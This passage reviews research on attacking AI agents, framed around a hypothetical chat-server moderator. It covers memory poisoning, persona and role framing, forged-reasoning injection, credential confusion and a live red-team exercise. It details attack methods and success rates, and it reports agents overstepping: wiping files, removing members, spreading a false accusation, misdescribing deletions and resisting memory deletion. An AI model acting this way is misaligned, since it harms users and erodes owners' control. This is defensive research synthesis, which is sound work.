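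Chance could account for part of the gap, since each set of related requests contained only about a hundred cases. But the draw would have to be unlucky, because multiplying even the lower ends of the three 95% confidence intervals gives 67%. More probably, the end-to-end tests differed from the tests of the separate stages. Pulipaka and colleagues describe the end-to-end results as coming from a "single-attack setting", whereas for the stage tests they added the successful false memories to a shared pool alongside harmless ones. An agent that holds several false memories might be easier to mislead than one that holds only one, though this is a guess. The 66% is the better upper end for an estimate of how often a whole attack works, because it comes from tests of whole attacks.

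The researchers also attacked real products by hand. ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi K2.6 did so in 22 of 25. The researchers had picked these attacks from ones that had already succeeded in the laboratory, so the results show that laboratory successes carry over to products, but not that 96% of attacks on Claude would work. The tests also measured only whether the false memory was stored.

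### Attackers who are ordinary users

Early experiments gave the attacker more power than a member of the radio server, who can only post messages. AgentPoison, from 2024, assumed an attacker who could write directly into an agent's memory or knowledge base. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports that the attack achieved 81.2% success at retrieval and 62.6% end to end while poisoning under 0.1% of the entries.

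Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, showed that an attacker can poison an agent's memory just by sending it messages. Their attack, MINJA, targets agents that save past requests with the reasoning that answered them, then retrieve similar cases as worked examples. The attacker is an ordinary user who shares the agent's memory with other users. His requests lead the agent to write reasoning that substitutes one thing for another, such as patient B's records for patient A's. The agent stores that reasoning as an example. When someone later asks about patient A, the agent retrieves the example and looks up patient B.

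The team tested this attack on a shopping agent, a health-records agent and a question-answering agent, all running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. On average, 98.2% of the attack requests produced the intended record, and 76.8% of later victim requests led to the attacker's reasoning, ranging from 57.0% for patient records to 98.9% for shopping with GPT-4o. The 76.8% average counts retrieval failures as failed attacks, so it is not the rate at which agents used the poisoned records they retrieved. The attacker also made 10 to 15 requests per target, whereas Pulipaka and colleagues gave their attacker one document.

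An owner would have trouble noticing the attack from the agent's other work. On requests that did not involve the victim, average performance fell by less than two percentage points on the shopping and health tasks. But it fell by 10 points on the question-answering task, possibly because false examples took the place of useful ones.

Shared memory makes MINJA dangerous to other people. If a personal assistant kept a separate memory for each user, an attacker could mostly mislead only himself, unless he got into somebody else's account. The radio server's moderator shares one memory across users because it could hardly keep a consistent record of warnings otherwise.

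### Attacks that arrive by email

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) tests an attack called GhostWriter, in which an attacker with no direct contact with the agent sends its user an email or calendar invitation that the agent processes automatically. The researchers adapted five agent designs to work as office assistants, ran each on four models, and gave each a memory of a simulated five-day working week. They then tried 16 attack scenarios, five times each, with aims such as corrupting the agent's information or getting it to send private details to an outsider.

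The agents stored about 98% of the false memories, and the average activation rate was about 60%. Torres and colleagues describe activation as what happens after retrieval, so the activation rate is closest to a use rate. Retrieval averaged about 94% with GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek V4-Flash. It was lower in some other combinations, partly because the weaker models more often distorted an email when converting it into a memory, and the entry then no longer matched the later request.

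The least vulnerable design was ExpeL, which stores successful sequences of actions and treats them as past examples instead of facts. Its activation rates ranged from 28% to 63% across the four models. MemoryOS also had a low activation rate, 42%, when running on the small model Llama 3.1 8B, but this was because the agent often failed to carry out even the legitimate part of the task.

The study also tested a conventional prompt-injection text in place of its own. This rarely caused an immediate failure except in ExpeL, which obeyed it 92% of the time, and in MemoryOS, where failure rates ranged from 1% to 22%. Most agents saved the text, but it changed their later behaviour in at most 16.7% of cases because it seldom resembled the user's later requests. ExpeL was by far the weakest of the five designs against ordinary injection but the safest against the memory attack, so tests of ordinary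 injection may reveal little about memory attacks.

### How the memory system changes the outcome

A false claim survives word for word if the moderator stores its whole conversation with a member, but may get lost if the moderator stores only a few extracted facts. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) compared five memory systems on this point. They built 155 long sequences of tasks covering office work, travel, banking and the workplace chat service Slack, with each task in its own session. One poisoned tool result appeared in each sequence, usually in the first task. The tasks after it were ordinary, so any effect on them had to come through memory.

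The table shows results for 93 sequences, each limited to one kind of work. The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, and the attack text had gone through a search adapted to each memory system.

| Memory system | What it stores | Stored at least part of the poison | Later tasks that retrieved it | Share of those that acted on it | All later tasks affected | Sequences affected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
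| A-MEM | Linked notes | 98% | 93% | 47% | 44% | 71% |
| Graphiti | Entities and relations | 100% | 31% | 30% | 9% | 30% |
| Letta | Layered memory with a core that is always in context | 96% | 72% | 64% | 46% | 51% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 77% | 72% | 29% | 21% | 40% |
| Memora | Facts linked to original episodes | 99% | 93% | 32% | 30% | 67% |

Here the rates can be multiplied because they come from the same sessions. For A-MEM, 0.93 × 0.47 gives the 44% of later tasks affected. The storage rate is not part of the product because the retrieval column already includes sequences in which nothing was stored.

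Graphiti stored some form of the poison every time but still had the lowest share of affected tasks. Its searches return short facts about how things are related, and these often omit the hostile part. In one banking run that Yang and colleagues inspected, the full text was in storage but no query retrieved it. Checking the memory would have suggested a serious compromise, even though the agent behaved normally. An owner who sees normal behaviour may also wrongly assume that the memory is clean.

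Before the search improved the wording, the poison affected fewer sequences in all five systems (46% for A-MEM and 17% for Letta, for instance) and had a stronger effect on the task in which it first appeared than on later ones. After the search, the effect was stronger on later tasks. With Letta, the agent carried out the attacker's aim in 26% of the original tasks and 46% of later tasks, so an owner who tested only for immediate misbehaviour would miss most of the damage.

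A poisoned entry can also lead to copies of itself in memory. If the agent acts on a false instruction and records what it did, that record becomes a second poisoned entry, which looks like a precedent. Yang and colleagues found such copies in every system they tested. With the improved wording, the share of Letta's poisoned retrievals that included at least one copy rose from under a quarter to more than half. Once copies exist, deleting the original entry may not be enough. A false rule about removing new accounts could lead the moderator to remove one, and the log entry for that removal could support the next.

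In sequences of up to 60 sessions that mixed all four kinds of work, the poisoning affected fewer tasks over time in four of the systems. In Letta, it affected around 15% of tasks throughout, probably because Letta's core memory enters the context in every session. In four systems, the attack also affected unrelated kinds of work, although less often than the kind it targeted.

### Single notes, fragments and dormant notes

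Gao and colleagues' benchmark tests the three kinds of poisoned memory described earlier: single records, fragments and dormant records. It contains 1,227 cases checked by hand. The researchers ran it on ten models and three types of memory, and compared each poisoned run with a clean one.

Without defences, the poison produced the attacker's intended response in 62.55% of cases on average. The rate varied little between models, from 54.67% for GPT-4o to 66.87% for GPT-5. The models gave the right response 94.40% of the time on the same tasks without poison, so general incompetence alone does not explain the failures.

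The kind of memory mattered more than the model. Single records worked in 45.37% of cases, fragments in 51.73% and dormant records in 76.72%. Dormant records take effect only on a particular occasion, which the benchmark supplies, and a record that mentions its occasion is probably easy to retrieve when it arises. In real use that occasion may never arise, so the 77% is the chance of harm if it does.

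Fragments have a different weakness, because the agent must usually recall several at once. If the moderator recalls the new parts supplier but not the supplier's address, it has nothing harmful to pass on. The agent would be less likely to recall the complete set if its memory were larger or its search narrower. *DriftGuard* (2026), a study of how to detect such attacks, names newer examples of both patterns. They include Trojan Hippo, whose planted memories become active on sensitive topics, and MemCollusion, which combines harmless-looking fragments.

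Gao and colleagues also tested whether the poison caused the bad responses. They took cases where an agent had given the attacker's answer, removed the poisoned record or set of fragments from what it retrieved, and ran the same request again. The agent then answered correctly in 95.7% of cases with single records, 88.9% with fragments and 92.2% with dormant records. This is stronger evidence than a high attack success rate alone, because some models might have given the bad answer without the poison.

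False memories also did more harm when they came from tool results or other agents than when they came from user messages. Memory that kept text intact was more vulnerable than memory that broke it into facts, which is consistent with the low rates that Yang and colleagues found for Graphiti and Mem0. A moderator that saves long extracts from linked pages would have both weaknesses, because the extracts come from tool results and are stored intact.

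### Do existing memories protect an agent?

Many of these experiments start with an empty or nearly empty memory. An agent that has worked for months would have thousands of entries, most of them true, and might retrieve those instead of a false one. The success rates measured in the laboratory could therefore be far too high.

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues tested this objection in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) by repeating MINJA on a health-records agent. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 52.94% on Llama 3.1 8B. When they gave the agent six legitimate memories, two of them about the targeted patient, the success rate fell to 6.67% on GPT-4o-mini and zero on Llama. They concluded that an attack on a real hospital system, with far more records, would be much harder than MINJA's original results imply.

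The drop is striking, but the test was small, with one pair of patients, 50 wordings of the same attack, and only two requests from the attacker before the victim's. The agent also retrieved the memories that needed the fewest single-character edits to match the new question. That method favours a legitimate question about the same patient over a longer one that names two patients. An agent that searches by meaning might rank them differently.

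The protection weakened when the agent retrieved more memories. In runs with four attack requests, increasing the number retrieved from three to ten raised the attack success rate from 6% to 38% on GPT-4o-mini and from 0% to 27.27% on Llama. The false records were already in memory, but they were not reliably included when the agent retrieved only three.

Dong and colleagues had run a similar check, with mixed results. They increased the number of harmless requests from 25 to 100 while keeping the attack the same size. Success fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on patient records, but only from 95.6% to 88.9% when the target was a medication, and from 98.9% to 97.8% on the shopping task. The researchers suggest that questions about patients are short and alike, so harmless records easily displace the false ones. Requests in the other two tasks were more varied, and adding unrelated ones did not displace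 the false records.

MemoryDojo offers the most realistic version of the test. Before the poisoned task, Yang and colleagues filled each memory with about 48 sessions of ordinary conversation, roughly 500 messages. Attacks then succeeded less often in every system. The highest rate was in Memora, where the poison affected 5.3% of later tasks. It affected none in Letta, which had been among the most vulnerable systems without a history. Attack success fell mainly because the systems retrieved the poison less often. In A-MEM and Memora, the retrieval rate dropped by more than 30 percentage points, but the agent remained about as likely to act on the poison when it was retrieved.

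Even so, the poison influenced at least one later task in 45% of the Memora sequences and 31% of the A-MEM sequences. A 5% rate per task adds up to a substantial risk over the dozens of tasks a moderator handles in a day. The objection therefore weakens the highest figures, which describe agents with little to remember, but it doesn't refute the claim that poisoning works.

True memories seem to protect an agent against a false one on the same subject, but an attacker can choose a subject on which the agent has none. The moderator may have many entries that would compete with a false claim about a well-known member, but none about somebody who joined yesterday. Crowding out also applies only to memories that the agent has to search for, such as old log entries. The moderator's main memory file is always in the context, so a false line there is always included, and true entries can help only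 by contradicting it.

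## Laboratory experiments on role framing and false authority

Role framing misleads an agent about who it is, who is speaking or what is going on, whereas a poisoned memory misleads it about facts. The mock trial on the radio server could mislead an agent about both who it was and what was going on. Researchers have proposed different mechanisms for these effects, and they have tested the framing of the agent's and the speaker's roles much more thoroughly than the framing of the situation.

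The first widely shared jailbreaks were role-plays. From late 2022, ChatGPT users passed around prompts that told the model to play an AI without rules. The best known was DAN ("do anything now"). Well-known jailbreaks of this sort now do badly on standard tests. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) cites OpenAI's own figures for six models up to GPT-5, on which standard jailbreaks succeeded at most 4% of the time. These figures are only indirect evidence about role-play today, since standard jailbreaks include other methods and newer models have followed GPT-5. The paper also cites studies in which human attackers who adapted their methods nearly always succeeded against models with near-perfect scores.

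### Who the agent takes itself to be

A language model first learns to continue all sorts of text, so it can write lines for almost any character. Later training teaches it to play one character by default, a helpful assistant that refuses some requests. If refusing is partly a trait of that character, the model might refuse less when it plays another.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the default character in the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. (Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text.) They had each model play 275 roles and answer 240 questions under five different prompts per role. Averaging the activations over a role's answers gave a vector for that role. They then defined a direction, the Assistant Axis, as

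a = (mean activation as the default assistant) − (mean of the role vectors)

Roles differed mainly in how much they resembled the default assistant, and this pattern was very similar in all three models (pairwise correlations above 0.92). Consultants and reviewers were close to the default, while bards and ghosts were far from it. In Qwen, "moderator" was among the five closest roles. When the researchers pushed activations away from the default assistant, the models more readily gave up their identity as an AI and fully adopted a role. A stronger push often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

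A model can also move along this axis during an ordinary conversation, which Lu and colleagues call persona drift. Coding and how-to questions kept the models near their default, but emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature moved them away from it. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama drifted until it encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts, although nobody had asked it to play a part. Keeping its activations within a normal range reduced the harm. One conversation doesn't establish how often drift leads to such harm, but the radio server's moderator could drift while comforting an unhappy member in the off-topic channel, even without an attacker.

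Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, tested the link between persona and refusal more directly, on two smaller models. They computed a direction *v* from prompts that told the model to be compliant or the opposite, and added it to the activations *h* at one layer:

h ← h + αv

On 313 harmful requests, Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, and Qwen2.5 7B's fell from 69.0% to 31.9%. However, Llama complied in only 42.2% of cases. In another 56.2%, its output was incoherent or only partly harmful.

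Removing the persona component from Llama's activations restored the refusal rate to 96.8%, whereas removing a random direction left it at 1.6%. The compliant persona's direction was close to perpendicular to the refusal direction, so the persona was not simply the reverse of refusal. Adding a refusal signal at an early layer did not restore refusals, but adding it at a late layer partly did. Zhong and Li infer that the model still computed that it should refuse, and that the persona kept this from reaching the output. Members of a chat server cannot edit activations, so the experiment suggests how a persona might suppress refusals but does not show that any message could do it as strongly.

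*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested written personas in a classic psychology task in which models allocate rewards between groups. Models refused far less often with either persona than with none. It is unclear whether this effect came from the traits in those personas or would occur with any assigned role.

OpenClaw agents always have a written persona. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reproduces the default persona file, SOUL.md, which opens with "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." It also includes an instruction to be careful with anything public. The opening could plausibly move a model away from its default character, though how far would depend on the model and the rest of the file.

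An agent's ordinary configuration can also lead to harm without an attacker. In *CONTRA*, Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2026) searched for harmless-looking configurations under which an OpenClaw-style agent would do something harmful with simulated tools. When the agent had a skill for using Slack, they found at least one such configuration in seven of eight scenarios, including one in which the agent impersonated a user in public channels. This figure does not measure how often the agent causes harm. The impersonation needed no change to the configuration, which suggests that an unusual persona did not cause it.

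### Who the agent takes the speaker to be

Providers train models to rank instructions by the role labels the harness attaches to them, but Ye and colleagues argue that models mostly infer who is speaking from how the text sounds.

To test this, they built a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. They took ordinary web text, wrapped identical passages in each of five labels (such as user text or tool output), and trained the probe to tell the labels apart. Because the words were the same, the probe could learn only what the label did to the activations. For each token *t* with activation *h*ₜ, it gives probabilities such as

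Userness(t) = P(user | hₜ)

The researchers then relabelled user messages from 200 real conversations as tool output. Userness stayed between 76% and 88% across four open models, whereas it should have dropped to about zero if the models had gone by the label.

Ye and colleagues exploited this weakness by imitating a model's own reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer and then act on it. The researchers added text in that style to a user's message, with an invented justification for a harmful request. Across 313 requests, the attack worked more than 80% of the time on o4-mini and two open OpenAI models, and 17–52% of the time on three GPT-5 models. Absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked about as often as plausible ones (60% versus 63%). But when another model rewrote the forged text in a different style while keeping the same argument,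 the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

Agents had the same problem when they summarised a web page. A conventional injected command got them to upload a secret file in 0–2% of attempts on most models and 26% on the weakest. Adding forged reasoning raised the rate to 56–70%.

The explanation also seems to apply to injections without forged reasoning. A further 1,000 attempts used the same command but varied the text around it, and some versions stated that the user had written the command. The attack succeeded in 2% of the attempts with the lowest Userness and 70% of those with the highest. Userness also predicted success among the versions that made this claim, so the claim alone does not fully explain the difference in success rates.

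Text also registered less as system text the later it came in the context, even when the researchers inserted system labels. This may help explain why long system prompts lose priority, which would be a problem for an owner whose rules take up several files.

Ye and colleagues conclude that, to a model, text that sounds like a role is indistinguishable from text that actually has that role. This goes slightly beyond their data, because they probed models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, not the GPT-5 models they attacked, and most of the agents resisted the conventional injections. They attribute this resistance to the agents having memorised attack patterns, which would help less against unfamiliar wording.

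Even perfectly reliable labels would not solve the radio server's problem, because the owner and the members all write in chat. Their posts may all reach the model as user text, distinguished only by name. If a plain statement about who wrote something can change how the model represents it, then a member's false statement can affect that representation, as can the harness's true one.

### Whose authority the agent is using

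An agent may also use the wrong person's authority even when nobody is trying to deceive it. Suppose the moderator books swap-meet tables for several organisers and remembers their logins. If it retrieves Alice's login while working for Bob, it may change Alice's booking. Security researchers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that uses one person's authority on behalf of another.

So, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, studied this problem in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps with 99 users. They split the risk into separate events:

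P(harm) = P(exposure) × P(misuse | exposure) × P(account changes | misuse)

When one shared memory held 763 past logins, the top five retrieved notes included somebody else's login for 84.7% of the apps that the tasks required. But the agents rarely used these logins. DeepSeek 4.1 Flash used one in none of 60 runs when the notes described past sessions, and in three of 60 when the notes presented the logins as facts about the current user.

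The researchers then built a harder case to find out what leads to misuse. They replaced the user's own login for one app with another person's valid login and varied only the wording. The table shows how many times out of 35 runs the agent acted in the other person's account.

| Model | Record without a name | Record with a name tag at the end | Note without a name | Note that names the account holder |
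|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 31 | 23 | 9 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31 | 28 | 20 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 15 | 12 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 33 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 28 | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 30 | 28 | 18 | 0 |

The records presented the logins as saved in the user's own earlier sessions and available for the agent to use directly. As So and colleagues admit, an agent that used them was arguably just following instructions. With no name in the record, the agents misused the login in 80–94% of runs, depending on the model, and changed the other person's account in up to 43%. When the researchers restored the user's own missing login alongside the other person's, misuse fell from 31 runs to one for DeepSeek and from 31 to none for Sonnet.

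The notes in the last two columns differ only in naming, so comparing them is the fairest test of its effect. Across these runs and a second set of tasks for DeepSeek and Sonnet, misuse fell from 92 of 305 runs to one. All but one of the 92 came from four models, and the two GPT-6 models and Grok hardly ever misused the notes in either form. The effect also appeared when the usernames were phone numbers, so it did not depend on matching a name to a similar username.

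Telling the agents to use a stored login only if it belonged to the person making the request reduced misuse less than putting a name on the record did. With this rule, misuse of the unnamed records fell from 31 runs to 13 for DeepSeek and from 31 to 25 for Sonnet.

Naming the account holder in notes helps only if the name is correct. When every note named the requester as the account holder, DeepSeek misused the other person's login in 13 of 35 runs and Sonnet in 19. In a small test with correct names, adding an unverified claim of authorisation to the prompt led DeepSeek to act in the other person's account in nine of ten runs and Sonnet in eight. Neither model did so without the claim. Correct names thus prevented accidents but gave little protection against someone who claimed to have permission. These rates do not estimate how often deployed agents misuse logins, because the researchers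 chose a high-risk setup to expose the effect of wording.

*MEMARENA* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) tested how assistants that remember private conversations respond to false claims of identity. The benchmark simulates 50 people over 15 days, then has one person ask another's assistant about a private matter. In 73 of the questions, the assistant should withhold the answer. For the impersonation test, the person asking claimed to be the assistant's owner or to have the owner's permission. The researchers gave the models the relevant conversations directly, so that a model that failed to find the answer would not be mistaken for one that chose to withhold it.

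Qwen3-8B disclosed the private fact 94.1% of the time when the person made no false claim, 90.4% when they claimed to be the owner, and 90.9% when they claimed permission. Mistral-7B's corresponding rates were 99.1%, 97.7% and 100%. The rates without a false claim were already so high that the test had little room to show an increase from impersonation, which could have raised Mistral-7B's rate by at most 0.9 percentage points.

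There are signs that impersonation might have had an effect if Mistral's rate had had more room to rise. A second scoring model put that rate at 82.6% without a false claim. By the same model's scoring, the two false claims lowered Mistral's combined score for privacy and usefulness by about 15 and 27 points. The researchers had altered only the questions that the assistant should not answer, so the drop probably reflects extra disclosures. Qwen showed no such drop.

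The assistants leaked information even when they had good information about who was asking. Qwen disclosed about as often when it was given the person's name and relationship to the owner as when it was given neither. In a separate test on five open models, Zhang and Ma added a label showing whether the person was allowed the answer. The models still disclosed 71–99% of the facts marked as denied. Zhang and Ma chose small models, with up to 32 billion parameters, because they can run on personal devices. Larger models may do better.

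### What situation the agent thinks it is in

In the mock trial, the moderator may know exactly who is speaking and still think a removal is only part of the game. Few experiments change the situation while keeping the speaker the same. In the reward task from *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, models refused at different rates for real and fictional groups. This suggests that fictional framing can affect refusals, but allocating rewards is very different from removing someone from a server.

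The reworded messages in the experiment by Ye and colleagues offer another rough test. They kept the invented reason why a request was acceptable but no longer sounded like the model's own reasoning. They succeeded about 10% of the time, compared with at most 4% for the bare requests. The invented reason may therefore have had a small effect of its own, although some of the original style could also have survived the rewording. For these models, the reason given for a request mattered much less than whether it sounded like the model's own reasoning.

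If an agent has stored details about a user's life, a harmful request may look like a personal need, even when nobody has invented a scenario to justify it. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) reports that adding persona fields, such as user profiles, to an agent's retrieved memories raised attack success by about 7% in two memory frameworks. The increase was largest for requests about self-harm and medical advice.

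Personal details can also make an agent more cautious. In *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8% of harmless tasks when given no information about the user, 38.1% when given a short biography, and 46.0% when the biography also disclosed a mental health condition. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 11.4%, 13.1% and 15.9%. Refusals of harmful tasks also rose on most models. Researchers studying framing therefore have to include harmless requests, or they may mistake general reluctance for better judgement.

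### Jailbreak, injection or mistake

A mock trial is a jailbreak if it gets an AI moderator to post something its provider forbids, and an injection if the players' votes get a member removed. If the moderator uses Alice's login for Bob because a note did not name Alice, it has made a mistake about authority. Role framing can contribute to any of these, so a single success rate for role framing would combine three different problems.

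To measure a jailbreak, researchers need to send the same forbidden request with and without the role and count the harmful answers. Counting refusals isn't enough, since Llama almost stopped refusing in Zhong and Li's experiment but complied with fewer than half of the requests. Its standard harm score of 7% would have suggested that it was still mostly safe.

To measure an injection, the request should be one that somebody is entitled to make. The useful quantity is the gap between how often the agent obeys that person and how often it obeys an impostor:

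D = P(obeys | entitled person) − P(obeys | impostor)

The gap is zero both for an agent that refuses everyone and for one that obeys everyone. Zhang and Ma's results allow a similar calculation for people who were and were not entitled to an answer, even without impersonation. Qwen3-8B answered 100% of the permitted questions and 94.1% of the forbidden ones, a gap of about six percentage points. Its main problem was that it hardly distinguished between the two groups, which a test of impersonation alone would have missed.

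An agent can be mistaken about authority without being attacked, so a test has to record whose authority the agent used. Task success is a poor substitute for that record. In AppWorld, So and colleagues found 29 runs that passed the official check even though the agent had used another person's account. In one run, the agent bought the right earbuds with someone else's saved card.

A good test of the radio moderator would send the same removal order from the owner's account, from a member's account, and from a member's account with a claim that the owner gave permission. Each version would appear once in ordinary conversation and once in the mock trial. If the moderator obeys the member only when he claims permission, it has been fooled about his authority. If it obeys him only during the trial, the game is the cause. Another version, in which the moderator watches the trial without taking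 part, would be needed to separate the effect of its role as judge from that of the fictional situation.

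## Live exercises in which people tried to subvert agents

In a live exercise, people talk to a working agent for days or weeks and change tactics according to its replies. In most of the laboratory experiments described so far, researchers instead repeated a prepared attack against a fixed set-up. Participants in live exercises can find weaknesses that nobody thought to put in a benchmark, but they seldom repeat an attack often enough to measure its success rate. Two such exercises are especially relevant to the radio server's moderator, because the agents kept notes and dealt with many people who wanted to mislead them. A university-led team ran one with OpenClaw agents, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran the other with an agent that managed a small shop.

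### Six agents and twenty researchers

*Agents of Chaos* describes the OpenClaw exercise. In February 2026, Shapira et al. put six agents on Discord, a chat platform, and invited colleagues to try to break them over two weeks. Twenty researchers took part. Each agent had its own virtual machine, persistent memory and email access, and it answered non-owners as well as its owner.

Four of the agents (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) ran on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The other two, Doug and Mira, ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and used a separate Discord server. The researchers wrote up 16 cases.

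| Case | Agents | Model | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ash | Kimi | Wiped its local email set-up to protect a non-owner's secret |
| 2 | Ash, Doug, Mira | Both | Carried out most non-owners' requests for commands, files and emails |
| 3 | Jarvis | Kimi | Disclosed private data inside emails that a non-owner requested |
| 4 | Ash, Flux | Kimi | Exchanged messages in a loop |
| 5 | Doug, Mira | Claude | Let a non-owner fill up their storage |
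| 6 | Quinn | Kimi | Lost its answers on political topics when the provider's service cut them off |
| 7 | Ash | Kimi | Gave in to growing demands after a privacy breach |
| 8 | Ash | Kimi | Accepted a false owner in a new private channel |
| 9 | Doug, Mira | Claude | Worked out together how to download research papers |
| 10 | Ash | Kimi | Enforced rules from a document that a non-owner could edit |
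| 11 | Ash | Kimi | Spread a false accusation |
| 12 | Ash | Kimi | Refused disguised instructions and fake system messages |
| 13 | Ash | Kimi | Refused to forge an email's sender |
| 14 | Jarvis | Kimi | Refused to alter stored emails |
| 15 | Doug, Mira | Claude | Rejected a false owner |
| 16 | Doug, Mira | Claude | Agreed to be more cautious after Doug warned Mira about a researcher |

In a revised edition of the study, Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up ignored OpenClaw's security advice about untrusted users. The results therefore don't describe an OpenClaw agent whose owner follows the documentation. The set-up is closer to that of the radio server, although the server's owner would have no reason to give her moderator an unrestricted command shell.

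### A constitution that an outsider could edit

One researcher, who was not Ash's owner, suggested that the two of them write a constitution for running the Discord server. The document was on GitHub, where the researcher could edit it at any time, and Ash saved a link to it in its memory file. The researcher could then change the rules without adding anything to Ash's memory.

Many of the changes were holidays on which agents had to behave in a special way. On one, they had to use comic voices, such as pirate talk. On another, they could send professional emails on request without permission. On a third, Agents' Security Test Day, Ash was supposed to manipulate other agents into shutting down. When the researcher prompted Ash to check what day it was, Ash tried to do this to Flux by email. The researcher also added a list of banned members with their alleged offences. When asked to enforce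 the list, Ash removed people from the server, including members of the research team.

In the episodes that Shapira and colleagues describe, the saved link led to these actions only when the researcher also sent a message that pointed Ash to the constitution or told it to apply the bans. The document gave Ash a reason to comply. Similarly, a member of the radio server who wants the moderator to remove five people would look less odd, and even helpful, if he asked it to apply the server's own ban list.

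Shapira and colleagues think the holidays also raised less suspicion than explicit rules would have. This is plausible, but they report no test of the same instructions without the constitution. Ash carried out many requests from non-owners during the exercise, and it might have removed the members if simply asked. The case shows that an agent will sometimes enforce rules that an outsider controls, but it is weaker evidence that Ash removed the members because of the constitution.

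Ash also sent Jarvis the link without being asked and explained what the document was for. If the other agents had adopted the constitution, a single edit could have changed the rules for all of them.

### A borrowed name

In another case, a researcher repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and said that such requests should go to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the account's fixed identifier was still the same and refused again.

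The borrowed name worked when the researcher opened a new private channel. Ash could not see the earlier conversation or its own warnings about the account there, and it inferred from the name and tone that it was talking to its owner. It began preparing to shut down, overwrote the files that held its memory, persona and tool settings, took a new name, and reassigned administrative access. The researcher did not have to plant a false memory first, because the missing context was enough to make Ash vulnerable.

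The damage to Ash's memory outlasted the conversation. Bau Lab's *How Three Bots Built Their Inner Lives* (2026), an analysis of the agents' files by the research group behind the exercise, compares two versions of MEMORY.md that Ash wrote ten minutes apart during the attack. In the later version, Ash still had its new name, Amber, and the attacker still controlled the contents. Ash got its old name back only in a separate recovery session, so closing the private channel alone would not have undone the attack.

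Several researchers had failed to impersonate an owner before one of them found this weakness. If they had stopped after the early failures, they might have concluded that Ash checked identities reliably.

After the two weeks ended, a researcher used the same impersonation of Chris to spread a false accusation. The researcher told Ash that someone called Haman Harasha was trying to harm Chris and all Jews, and ordered it to warn as many people as possible. The name is Hebrew for "Haman the wicked", the villain of the Book of Esther, but Ash acted on the order immediately. It emailed its contacts, and within minutes several participants were asking about the message. It also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, but the site had suspended its account for an unrelated reason.

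This attack relied on a false identity, so it is poor evidence of what an ordinary member could get an agent to broadcast, but it does show how far one mistake about who is speaking can spread. If the radio moderator warned every member about a named fraudster, a later correction might not reach all of them.

### Guilt over a real mistake

Ash published an account of its first week on Discord and Moltbook that named six researchers without their consent. One of them complained. Ash apologised and offered to remove his name, which would have been a proportionate remedy.

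He rejected the offer and kept asking for more. Ash showed him the full document, deleted the researchers' names and details from its memory file and daily logs, and offered him a record of the deletions. It then agreed to leave the server, but only an administrator could remove it, and he treated its continued presence as a further violation. Meanwhile, Ash turned away users who had no part in the dispute. It announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it had no way to mute the channel and answered each new person who wrote.

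Ash made things worse by describing its own memory inaccurately. It claimed the record was gone, but the names it had deleted from its files were still in the current session's context. A second researcher noticed that it still knew who the first researcher was. Ash correctly explained the difference between its files and its context, but by then the explanation looked like an excuse, and the first researcher used it as further proof of dishonesty.

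Ash continued to resist the demand that it delete its entire memory file. It briefly offered to do so, then withdrew the offer and refused even when the researcher made deletion a condition of forgiveness. After more than an hour, the owner ended the dispute by telling Ash that this was its server and that it should remove anyone who wanted it gone. Ash immediately agreed to stay.

This case is hard to classify because the complaint was justified and the researcher was entitled to ask Ash to remove his name, but not to decide what it remembered about other people or whether it stayed on the server. The pressure worked only while the owner was absent, and Ash still gave the owner's word priority once he intervened. That is somewhat reassuring, but the radio server's owner would be asleep for a third of the day, when similar pressure could work.

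### Attacks that failed

One researcher tried to hide instructions or make them look official. The researcher first asked Ash to publish a supposed system update on Moltbook. The text, partly encoded in Base64, contained instructions for other agents to send their identifiers to an outside address and spread a false alarm about lost data. Ash decoded the text and refused to publish it. The researcher then put similar instructions in a picture of a corkboard. Ash read the picture, recognised the earlier attack and refused again.

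The same researcher sent fake configuration commands for switching off Ash's safety filters, then asked how to start a car without its key. Other messages combined fake administrator tags with a cartoon role-play. Ash refused all of these and said that "fake authority tags don't grant authority."

Shapira and colleagues report consistent refusals across more than 14 variations of the attack. They mention this number when discussing the fake tags, but their website applies it to the whole case. Either way, the number is too small to show that such attacks rarely work. If each attempt had a 19% chance of success, 14 independent attempts would still all fail about 5% of the time.

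A researcher wrote to Doug and Mira from his own email address, claiming to be their owner, Andy. He said that an impostor had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts, and asked them to ignore the "fake" Andy until he recovered his credentials. Both agents correctly refused.

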